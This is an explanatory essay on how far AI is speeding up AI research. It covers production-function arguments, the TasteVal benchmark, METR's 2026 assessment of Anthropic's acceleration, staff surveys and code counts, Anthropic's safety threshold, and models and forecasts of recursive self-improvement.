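In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland imagine three companies that use the same total compute (10 million years of work by one H100 GPU) but have very different workforces.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
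| Ability | The median at a leading AI company | Like a leading AI company's staff | Like the 100 best in the world |
| H100 GPUs | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

NormalCorp resembles a future AI company with human staff. AutomatedCorp represents the same company with 200,000 AI researchers who think 50 times as fast, so they experience a calendar year as 50 years. SlowCorp illustrates how the reverse change would affect people.

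Most readers would expect SlowCorp to achieve little in its week, despite all its chips. Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would match SlowCorp's total progress in at most a tenth of its year. They argue that going from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is at least as big an improvement as going from SlowCorp to NormalCorp, so it should also speed up progress at least tenfold, with a best guess of 20-fold. Anyone who thinks slow researchers would greatly slow a company's progress but fast ones would hardly help has to explain why returns to labour should run out at exactly the speed of human thought.

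Greenblatt and Lifland treat 50 times as many researchers as equivalent to only about 3.2 times as much labour. Multiplying this by the 50-fold speed gives a labour multiple of about 160. Under Cobb–Douglas with equal weights, that would raise the pace of research about 13-fold, and the researchers' greater ability would have to multiply labour by another 2.5 to reach the guess of 20. Under Cobb–Douglas with a compute weight of two thirds, a labour multiple of 160 would raise the pace only 5.4-fold. With ρ = −0.4, no amount of labour would raise the pace 20-fold at either weight.

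The two changes may not be symmetrical. Greenblatt and Lifland note that a week is an awkwardly short time for people to start and finish anything, so the short schedule may hurt SlowCorp beyond the hours it loses. A few excellent researchers may also matter more than a high average, and SlowCorp has lost its best people.

A deeper objection is that companies already balance their spending on labour and compute. A wheat farmer with the right amounts of land and water would lose most of the crop with a hundredth of the water but gain little from a hundred times as much. NormalCorp might likewise lose a lot with far less labour but gain little from far more, if its compute stayed the same. Greenblatt and Lifland reply that companies can't buy people who think 50 times faster at any price, so their present spending doesn't show what such speed would be worth. They add that compute for AI research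 has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012 without an obvious break in its usefulness.

SlowCorp is also hard to imagine fairly. A company that had always had slow staff and abundant chips would have built its methods around them, with automatic searches through many settings and training runs that finish in a day, so it would do better than a present-day company that suddenly lost most of its labour. Similarly, AutomatedCorp's advantage would be smaller at first and grow as it reorganised. The thought experiment therefore makes a ceiling of two or three hard to believe, but it provides no independent evidence for 20.

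### Choosing better experiments

If labour is to replace compute, researchers have to learn more from each experiment. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI models do this. "Research taste" is researchers' term for the judgement to pick good problems, design informative experiments and interpret the results. TasteVal gives the models a problem, so it tests only design and interpretation.

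The test's eight tasks come from AI research, such as choosing training text for a small language model or making a model resist hostile prompts. The test divides the work between two agents to separate judgement from programming skill. The model under test acts as the Researcher, which describes experiments in words and reads the reports. A Coder, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the programs and runs them on a single H100 GPU. Each attempt ends after 40 hours of GPU time or 120 hours in total.

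Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and gave them the same Coder and the same limits. At least two experts tried each task, and the best attempt became the standard. A model's efficiency score is the GPU time that the expert needed to reach a certain result, divided by the time the model needed. A model that takes 20 hours to match what the expert reached in 40 scores 2. (Jaffe and Sherburn call this ratio a compute multiplier, but it measures the use of experiments, not better ways of training.)

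The best of the 20 models, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An average attempt cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 0.03. The best models' scores doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and about every three months after that.

The quality of the final results improved much more steadily, doubling every 14.6 months throughout. One likely reason for the difference is that scores rise slowly late in an attempt, so a slightly better result can correspond to many hours saved. The recent doublings in efficiency therefore don't mean models' discoveries became twice as good every three months.

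The strongest experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs and later ignored any improvement smaller than that, whereas Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check the result. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the models' final solutions by originality, and none contained anything new to the research literature. The experts' solutions didn't either, so the tasks may not require invention.

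In the production functions, better judgement acts like extra compute. If a laboratory's staff had been as good as TasteVal's experts, a score of 2.3 would raise K from 1 to 2.3. With equal weights, this would make research 1.5 times as fast under Cobb–Douglas, and under CES it would multiply any ceiling by 2.3. Davidson's argument that clever researchers can get more out of scarce compute has some experimental support, though only for small tasks.

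Leading laboratories run much larger experiments, many at once, and often lack a clear measure of success. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency score fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The experts had always known the scoring method, so 0.54 understates how the model would compare with people under equal conditions. With so few tasks, the drop could also be due to chance.

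Jaffe and Sherburn also tested whether more thinking saves experiment compute. They ran Opus 5.0 at three levels of reasoning effort, then forced it to keep thinking between experiments until it had written at least 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. Efficiency rose at each step. With forced thinking, the model was 1.38 times as efficient as at the highest normal setting, but the confidence interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the last step may have brought no gain. When forced to think, the model often wrote down the result it expected and the conditions for stopping a run early.

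The extra thinking raised the total cost by 53%, more than the gain in efficiency. It would not be worth the money on these tasks, where 40 hours of GPU time costs only $100, but it could be in a large laboratory, where a single experiment may use thousands of GPUs and the thinking costs little by comparison.

A researcher who could predict results perfectly would not need experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn had models predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and the results of earlier runs. Predicting that each score would match the previous one gave an average error of 0.61 on their scale, and random variation between runs made an error below about 0.21 impossible. The best models have closed about half of the gap between those two errors. If the trend continues, models will have closed 90% of it by October 2030.

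## Speedups measured in AI laboratories

The formulas for research speed start from a labour multiple, which researchers had to guess until recently. Since 2025 they have also tried to measure the speedup by timing programmers, polling staff, counting code and tracking how fast new models improve. The most thorough attempt so far is an assessment of Anthropic that METR published on 5 November 2026.

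### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR staff examined Anthropic's research from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Their list of what they saw, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, includes test scores of unreleased models, the compute used for training, headcount, spending on AI agents, surveys of staff, and records of which employees had contributed to which advances. METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

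The central published measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's index combines results on many benchmarks into a single score, so that researchers can compare models that took different tests. METR plotted the scores of Anthropic's models against time and compared the slope before and after October 2025. The later points include three unreleased models, which finished training between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

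The index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. In one year, Anthropic's models improved about as much as they would have in two years at the old rate. Luisa Rodriguez, who presented the findings in a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, says METR repeated the analysis with other statistical methods, other sets of benchmarks and some models left out. Almost every version produced a similar result.

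METR's overall judgement also draws on evidence it could not publish. It thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true multiple were nearer 1.3 or 3. This range is wider than the confidence interval, which covers only the statistical error in the slopes, not the possibility that the index itself is misleading.

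The estimate applies only to well-specified tasks whose results a test can mark right or wrong. METR is less sure how much of the acceleration carries over to broader, vaguer work.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

A ratio of two slopes compares Anthropic only with its own past. To get a progress multiple, which compares Anthropic with the same company without AI, METR had to work out what else had changed.

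The simplest alternative explanation for the acceleration is computing power. Anthropic uses far more of it than it used to, but METR is confident that training compute has not been growing any faster than before, or at least not in a way that explains the acceleration. Rodriguez lists three other possible causes: a hiring spree, a large stock of new data and a research breakthrough. METR thinks such causes may have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted. Its best guess, which it calls very uncertain, is that AI accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

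Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure. The published evidence comes partly from interviews, in which researchers said that AI had greatly sped up work in their own areas. One said that some very promising directions came entirely from how easy it was to give Claude ten ideas and see which worked. Staff told METR that AI helps mainly as an assistant and makes few contributions entirely on its own, though they see early signs of such contributions in several parts of the training process.

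METR also cites the timing as evidence for AI's role. The index starts to climb faster in October 2025, around when Claude became good enough to write code by itself for hours. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because METR believes that other causes, perhaps new data or a breakthrough, also played a large part in late 2025, so the match in timing may be partly luck. The case for AI as the main cause rests more on what happened during 2026, and most of that evidence is secret.

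The two estimates together give a rough progress multiple. Let the old pace be 1 and the present pace 2. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2, so

progress multiple = 2 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 1.7

With METR's lowest and highest values for the present pace, 1.3 and 3, the same calculation gives 1.2 and 2.1. If AI accounts for only half of the increase, a doubled pace corresponds to a multiple of 1.3. All these figures are calculated as if AI gave no help before October 2025. If it did help, the figures would be higher, because the old pace would have been lower without it.

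Several people who follow the subject closely had expected a smaller speedup. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had forecast 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, and later said he had been seriously wrong.

### Objections and answers

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages to Anthropic, which could remove any non-public information. METR was free to publish its conclusions and to say that Anthropic had made cuts, but not to reveal what was cut. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including its analysis of what might slow further progress. METR concedes that readers must rely on its judgement far more than they should have to. People who saw all the evidence still disagreed about it. Much of it could be interpreted in several ways, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to fit it together.

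Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the cuts in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). McCandlish accepts that the cuts make METR's work harder to check, but argues that the details are commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. This is a reasonable ground for secrecy, but it doesn't make the evidence easier to assess. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic's complaint that the report "is missing too much", and notes that Cotra, who defends the finding, also wants far more concrete evidence.

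The same article reports doubts about METR's independence, because METR can study Anthropic only with the company's consent. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, but AI companies give it access to their models and free tokens. METR found more acceleration than Anthropic had publicly reported, which counts against a simple bias in the company's favour.

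The philosopher Toby Ord objects to this reading of the index because Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. Rodriguez reports that when Ord allows for this jump, the remaining acceleration is only about 1.4-fold.

Anthropic's own figures give a similar result. The company calculated that an early version, Mythos Preview, scored 5.8 points above a trend that had been rising by 13.6 points a year. That lead equals 0.43 years of progress at the old rate, and subtracting it from the 1.9 years Anthropic gained leaves about 1.5. But the old trend probably also included jumps from larger training runs. If so, removing only the latest jump would understate the acceleration, so 1.4 is better treated as a low estimate than as a correction.

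Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, replies to Ord that the index was never METR's main reason, only the part of the evidence that Anthropic did not redact. METR says the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. That answer deserves some weight, given how much METR saw, but outsiders cannot test it.

Released models alone show less acceleration. Someone looking only at them, as thezvi acknowledges, could see a single step up at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate of improvement. Claude Opus 4.7, released after Mythos Preview, scored only about one point above the old trend. But it was weaker than Mythos Preview, so it shows little about how fast Anthropic's best models were improving. The evidence that the acceleration continued comes from the three unreleased models, which stay on the steeper line after Mythos. The result therefore depends on scores for models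 that outsiders can't use.

Anthropic's acceleration also looks smaller when its models are compared with its rivals' models instead of its own earlier ones. METR suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up, or that rivals had tuned their models more closely to the tests. If Anthropic was catching up, part of its speed may have come from using methods that others had already shown to work, an advantage that a company in the lead would not have. Rodriguez reports that the economist Karthik Tadepalli tried to check the finding with public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, and came away convinced. But the assessment covers only Anthropic, and there is no comparable outside study of OpenAI or Google.

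The benchmarks are another weak point. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that tests select for clear-cut tasks and that real research is much messier. Naam draws mainly on OpenAI's and Google's records of how their staff use AI, and complains that Anthropic has not released equally detailed data.

METR includes this problem in its list of limitations, which appears in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. METR might be overestimating the acceleration because the index favours tasks that are easy to check, because causes other than AI get too little weight, or because Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. It might be underestimating the acceleration because some growth rates have recently risen further, because AI is taking over more research tasks, or because the index has sometimes lagged behind real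 effects. METR's example of such a lag is mathematics, where AI's test scores have not started rising much faster, although AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

The objections make the figure of 1.9 less certain, but they don't support any particular alternative. An acceleration between 1.4 and 2 would be consistent with most of them, and METR's range includes values below 1.4.

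### Why staff report a twelvefold gain

Anthropic's employees give a much higher figure. In informal polls on the company's Slack in October 2026, users of its best unreleased model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive. Cotra compared this self-reported labour multiple with her calculated figure of ten.

The estimates have risen quickly. A contributor to the forum LessWrong, wunan, quotes an earlier Anthropic system card (the document a company publishes about a new model and its tests) in which heavy users reported a median gain of 2x and a mean of more than 3x. The figure for Mythos was 4x. Staff reported about 6x for Mythos 5 a few months before the October polls, in which the figure was 12x.

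METR considers the polls very weak evidence. Staff answered them with little effort, and a gain for one person isn't the same as a gain for the company. A few very high answers can also pull the mean far above what most people reported. If nine people report a gain of 3 and the tenth reports 100, the mean is 12.7. This evidently happened in the earlier system card, where the mean was well above the median.

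METR (2026) criticised a survey in Anthropic's risk report of February 2026. It found the sample too small, the answer options too coarse and the questions poorly framed, and concluded that the results gave little evidence about the overall level of risk. In its own survey of AI use, METR says the method's most serious weakness is that people struggle to answer complicated numerical questions. The question about working without AI gets harder to answer every year, because many employees have not worked that way for a long time and have to imagine it.

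It is also unclear how the polls relate to progress. When the survey figure was 4, Redwood Research understood Anthropic to be suggesting that overall progress might double only when the figure reached about 40. Redwood understood a model by the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, to put the required labour multiple at around 8. METR estimated that progress had roughly doubled by the time the polls reached 12. The surveys differed, so this does not test either prediction, but it suggests that 40 was too high.

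### Felt speed and measured speed

The best-known evidence against self-reports is a randomised trial by METR (2025). Experienced programmers listed tasks they needed to do anyway on open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. Those tasks took 19% longer than the ones without AI.

Afterwards, the programmers estimated that AI had cut their working time by about 20%, which would be a labour multiple of 1 ÷ 0.8, or 1.25, on these tasks. The measured multiple was 1 ÷ 1.19, or 0.84, so they had overestimated it by a factor of about 1.5. An error of the same proportion would reduce the 12 in Anthropic's polls to 8, but the error could differ for other people, other tools and a much larger gain.

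METR calls the trial a snapshot of early 2025. The tools were much weaker than those of late 2026, and the programmers knew their projects so well that help was worth less to them than to a newcomer. We can therefore learn almost nothing from the slowdown about what AI does for researchers today. The gap between felt and measured speed is more likely to have lasted, because it concerns people's judgement rather than the tools' ability.

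METR (2026) collected newer data on how AI affects software developers. The results suggested a speedup but were hard to interpret, because some developers no longer wanted to take on tasks without AI. A trial that loses the people and tasks that benefit most will understate the benefit. As the tools improve, a fair comparison group becomes harder to find, which helps explain why METR now relies on surveys and company records despite their faults.

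### Counting code, tasks and experiments

Companies can also count what their staff and AI agents produce. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers each contributed 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. By the third quarter, the figure was 45 times the 2024 level, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. In September, Claude wrote 90% of the contributions to the company's code.

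These figures measure output in one activity. Kwa used standard economic models to estimate what the eightfold increase implies for the labour multiple. If each line is as good and as concise as before, all the models he tried give a multiple above 2 from programming agents alone. Others at METR disagree with this conclusion.

A simple version of such a model shows why the answer is much smaller than 8. Suppose that research output is a Cobb–Douglas function of code and everything else researchers do, and that code has a weight of one third. Eight times as much code then multiplies output by 8^(1/3), or 2, and 45 times as much multiplies it by only about 3.6. The true gain is smaller if AI writes longer code than people would, or code that nobody would have bothered to write.

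Anthropic also estimates how much of its AI research Claude "leads", meaning Claude carries the work through while people supervise. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it put the share at under 1% in February and 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models for these ratings, so the models' errors could affect the trend.

The share of work that Claude leads has to be converted into a speedup. If that work used to take 26% of researchers' time and now takes them none, the labour multiple from this work alone is 1 ÷ 0.74, or 1.35. The true contribution could be lower, because supervision takes time. The figure also leaves out the help that Claude gives with the other 74% of the work. METR's interviews suggest that this help is the larger part of Claude's contribution.

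OpenAI's September 2026 report on research acceleration uses a different unit, the amount of work agents do relative to the staff. It reports 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human labour. If an agent's workday were worth as much as a person's, and people's own work continued unchanged, each human day would yield 4.1 days of work in total. But this gain would come from adding workers, which helps research less than making workers faster.

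OpenAI also tracks the number of experiments per researcher. That figure could rise because AI writes the code for experiments faster, but it would also rise if OpenAI bought more chips or if researchers ran many small tests instead of a few large ones. More experiments bring faster progress only if researchers still learn about as much from each one as before.

| Measure | Figure | What it measures |
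|---|---|---|
| Growth of Anthropic's index, METR | 1.9 | Progress compared with an earlier period |
| The same, if progress doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase | About 1.7 | Progress multiple |
| Anthropic's Slack polls | About 12 | Labour multiple, self-reported |
| METR's 2025 trial | 0.84 | Labour multiple, on programming tasks |
| Code per Anthropic engineer, third quarter of 2026 | 45 | Throughput of code |
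| Agent-workdays per human workday, OpenAI | 3.1 | Throughput relative to the staff |
| Research led by Claude | 26% | Share of work |

Only the second of these figures is a progress multiple, and none of them measures serial speed. The counts of code, tasks and agents' workdays measure activity, not how much faster AI improves as a result.

### Anthropic's own threshold

The difference between 1.7 and 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra, Anthropic reaches the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research, and if automation is a plausible cause, as opposed to faster growth in compute or other inputs. Anthropic then plans to protect its models much more strongly against theft and monitor its AI development more closely.

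The company's published estimates of the acceleration rose during the autumn, from at least 1.5 in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 to 1.7 in the one for Haiku 5.5. METR's estimate of 1.9 is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. All three estimates compare the present with the past.

Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 stated that progress had sped up by less than a factor of 2. METR got 1.97 using the company's private numbers, so the statement was literally correct, but by a margin far smaller than the uncertainty in the measurement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. It also considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold, and thinks the public report understated the acceleration overall.

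Anthropic changed its position within days of METR's publication. Zinner (2026) compares the documents in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. In an amended prospectus from early November, Anthropic warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November, it stated in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, it announced in a further amendment to the prospectus that the company had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner points out that the last two statements can both be true, since one concerns a single model and the other concerns the direction of the company's research. The determination is therefore partly a forecast, and it doesn't independently confirm METR's measurement. McCandlish had promised a separate report with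 Anthropic's own analysis of its pace.

In December, InfoCity's *Anthropic поставил на паузу обучение новой модели Claude из-за риска бесконтрольного саморазвития* (2026) reported that Anthropic had postponed the start of its next flagship training run by six weeks, to January 2027, to improve its safety systems. It also described a new rule that staff must wait 14 days before using a freshly trained model to speed up further development. If this report is accurate, Anthropic's index may rise more slowly in 2027 even if AI helps its researchers as much as before, so a lower reading would not by itself show that the help had stopped working.

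## Whether the research speedup feeds on itself

If better AI speeds up research, and faster research produces better AI sooner, the doubled pace that METR reported at Anthropic could keep rising by itself. This loop is called recursive self-improvement (RSI). Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes it as a series of handovers in which each new model does more of the coding and experiments, so the next one arrives sooner and people have less time to check that it is safe. But ideas get harder to find, so each improvement takes more research than the last. Progress accelerates only if AI adds research capacity faster than the problems get harder.

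### The threshold

Suppose AI does all the research in a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips. The laboratory can then speed up its research only by making its software more efficient, so that the same chips do more work. Let r, the returns to research, be the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Progress speeds up if r is above 1, because each doubling of research then more than doubles efficiency, and slows down if r is below 1.

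In this example, a round lasts until the total research done so far has doubled, and the laboratory then switches to an improved model. Each round therefore needs twice as much research as the one before. The first round takes 12 months. With r = 1.5, efficiency rises 2.8-fold per round, so the second round takes 12 × 2 ÷ 2.8, or about 8.5 months. With r = 0.5, efficiency rises only 1.4-fold, so the second round takes 17 months.

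| | r = 1.5 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| First round | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second round | 8.5 months | 17 months |
| Third round | 6 months | 24 months |
| Efficiency after three rounds | 23 times the original | 2.8 times the original |

With r = 1.5, the rounds shrink so quickly that infinitely many would fit into 41 months. That can't happen in practice, because training and testing a new model takes time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) calls the time for one loop the generation time, and shows that growth can't become infinite at a finite date unless the generation time rapidly approaches zero. Even if it doesn't, growth can still be faster than exponential. If every round in the example also needed a three-month training run, the first three would take 35.5 months instead of 26.5, but each would still be shorter than the one before.

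The threshold matters less if companies keep adding to their stock of chips, because even a loop too weak to sustain itself could then produce very fast progress. If that stock doubled every year, efficiency would eventually double once a year with r = 0.5 and four times a year with r = 0.8.

### Estimates of the returns

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* compares how fast AI software improves with how fast the number of human researchers grows. It concludes that software is probably improving faster than research effort is growing, which would put r above 1. A "software intelligence explosion" is an acceleration that sustains itself with a fixed amount of computing power.

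That calculation assumes AI that can do all of the research. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from October, drops this assumption. The usual formula for research lets enough weak researchers replace any strong one, so some number of first-year students would match Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and divides research into tasks, some of which AI can't do at all. Two quantities then matter:

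- Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do.
- Efficiency is the amount of research that a given amount of computing power delivers on those tasks.

If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people limit research output. With Tadepalli's central value for how well tasks can replace one another, an AI that could do half the tasks would raise output at most 5.9-fold, however fast and cheap it became. If it could do 90% of them, the limit would be about 370-fold. If only capability improves, the laboratory spreads the same amount of AI labour over more tasks. An explosion therefore needs returns above 1 on both measures.

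For efficiency, Tadepalli pools four estimates and finds that the computing power needed for a given level of performance falls about 2.5-fold a year. Research staff at leading laboratories grew about 2.4-fold a year. These are 0.92 and 0.86 as logarithmic growth rates, so the returns are 0.92 ÷ 0.86, or about 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

Nobody has a full list of research tasks, so Tadepalli estimates capability from METR's time horizon. Judging by the lengths of METR's 96 test tasks, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that previously only people could do. Tadepalli attributes just 46% of the horizon's growth to better methods and the rest to extra computing power, which the loop would not supply. The estimated capability returns are still 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

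Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of them, and only the efficiency return fell short in another 37%. Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because the input ranges merely span the published evidence. The result depends mostly on how fast efficiency improves. Explosions occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

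In the model, all chips run AI researchers and none run experiments, so the 49% applies to a laboratory that never has to wait for an experiment. If compute for experiments runs short, an explosion is less likely than the simulations suggest.

Tadepalli also assumes that AI can do every task up to a certain length and none beyond it. Real success rates also depend on the kind of work. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that its agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run its models. If AI keeps failing at some short tasks, people's share of the work will shrink more slowly than the time horizon implies.

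Cunningham and colleagues, whose paper appeared in September, also separate capability from efficiency. According to Tadepalli, they focus on directly measuring how strongly progress responds to changes in each, rather than deriving this from a model of tasks. Their approach needs fewer assumptions but makes less use of historical data. Both papers came out before METR's report on Anthropic.

### Cotra's extrapolation

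The day after METR published, Cotra argued that the acceleration could compound. She reasons that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, researchers must already be working about ten times faster. Better models should speed them up further, which would bring still better models sooner. If the acceleration does compound, she concludes, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

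The date depends on how much progress it takes to raise the pace again. An "old year" here means the progress that Anthropic used to make in 12 months. At twice the old pace, the next old year of progress takes six months. If, for illustration, each old year of progress doubles the pace, the following ones take three months, six weeks and so on, and the whole series adds up to 12 months. If doubling the pace takes two old years of progress, the series adds up to 24 months. Without compounding, the company continues to make two old years of progress per calendar year.

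METR's main measurement can't distinguish these cases, because it compares the average slope before October 2025 with the average slope since. A steeper average slope shows that progress became faster, but not whether it is still accelerating. The evidence for compounding is less direct. According to The Indian Express, METR found that AI's contribution had grown over time.

METR also looked for limits that might stop the acceleration in the next 12 months, such as shortages of data, training compute or experiment compute. In a passage that thezvi quotes, METR reports seeing no evidence of a significant one. But its view changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it isn't confident in its assessment.

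### How the AI Futures Project reaches 2027

In August, the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the group's forecasts only slightly earlier. The group made a much bigger shift toward earlier dates after METR's report. All the forecasters in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. AI reaches that level roughly when a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

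Their starting point is the progress multiple of about 1.7 that METR's estimates imply. They then use several methods to estimate a date:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement at a constant pace | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing gain in research speed per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
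| Extend the labour multiple that staff report, as an exponential | Mid-2028 |
| Simulate the feedback, keeping only runs that match the multiple of 1.7 | February 2027 (median) |

The methods based on research judgement, automation figures and staff reports leave out any further speedup from automation. Their dates therefore depend only on recent trends continuing, not on any feedback beyond what has already happened.

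The AI Futures Model includes this feedback. It generates many possible histories, each with different values for unknown quantities, such as how quickly AI's research judgement improves. Lifland and colleagues keep the histories in which AI speeds up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026. In the median one, AI already has the judgement of a typical human researcher by September 2026. More automation then speeds up progress further, which leads to the early predicted date. If the histories must also show a 1.2-fold speedup in May 2026, the predicted date is later, because AI's effect grows more slowly in those histories than in most that reach 1.7.

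The February date deserves little weight. Even in the fastest version of the model, a multiple of 1.7 or more by November had less than a 4% chance. The filter therefore keeps a small, unusual group of histories from a model that had predicted poorly. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the poor prediction but reached no firm conclusion. The agreement between the simpler methods is also weaker evidence than it appears, because most of them rely on METR's estimate or Anthropic's own figures.

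Others who take the report seriously are more cautious. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and worries that some people now expect full superintelligence that year rather than just consider it possible. The post also quotes Lifland as moving his median from about 2030 to 2027.

### The case that the loop is too weak

Two months before METR's report, Ramez Naam argued in *Can AI self-improvement overcome diminishing returns?* that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, even if AI did the research without human help. His main evidence comes from OpenAI. Its researchers used 124 times as many tokens per person as before, and its engineers shipped about 7 times as many lines of code, but the number of experiments per researcher was only 1.6 times its 2025 average.

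The 124-fold rise in tokens is almost seven doublings, while the 1.6-fold rise in experiments is about two thirds of one, so each doubling of tokens came with about a tenth of a doubling in experiments. Naam expects further losses between experiments and progress. If his measure of strength is comparable to r, a loop 5 to 10 times too weak has an r of 0.1 to 0.2, well below the bottom of Tadepalli's range.

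But tokens are a poor measure of research effort, because a laboratory can use far more of them on work of little value. The supply of chips also limits the number of experiments, and researchers may learn more from each experiment than they used to. Naam concedes that this was not a controlled experiment and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. His figures also cover AI that mostly assists people, and the feedback loop could become stronger once AI can carry out whole projects.

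Naam doubts that adding more copies of an AI would help much. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, another essay from before METR's report, he argues that parallel agents solve many problems sooner but add little ability to solve harder ones. The experiments at Meta, in which a better model helped more than a larger team, are consistent with this.

After METR's report, Naam added that AI could do real research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google with 80% success. Estimates of these time horizons based on benchmarks were 33 and 41 times as long. This gap alone doesn't refute Tadepalli's calculation, which uses the growth of the time horizon, not its length. But Naam also found that OpenAI's real time horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicted, which is more damaging to the calculation.

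OpenAI's November data also suggest a weaker feedback loop than METR found at Anthropic. Mother Jones reported that OpenAI's rate of progress on a similar index rose only slightly. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models had gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. That is about 1.2 times as fast, and AI may account for only part of the increase.

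A survey of 101 OpenAI research staff gives a similar figure. To keep their AI agents for three months, the median respondent would give up 30% of the team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. Under Cobb–Douglas with equal weights, those answers imply that the agents make research about 1.2 or 1.3 times as fast. Staff also said that the main ideas behind the company's latest models still came mostly from people. But between March and October, the agents' success rate on research tasks that take a person two to four hours rose from 23% to 46%, according to OpenAI.

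Rising spending may explain part of Anthropic's acceleration. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last, and their model suggests that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, according to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*. After METR's report, some sceptics at OpenAI and Google DeepMind said that Anthropic's spending on compute seems to be growing even faster than its models' abilities, according to Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* (2026). METR ruled out only faster growth in training compute as an explanation, and extra compute for experiments could also speed up research. A company can't increase its spending this quickly forever, so if money drove much of the acceleration, progress would slow when spending growth did.

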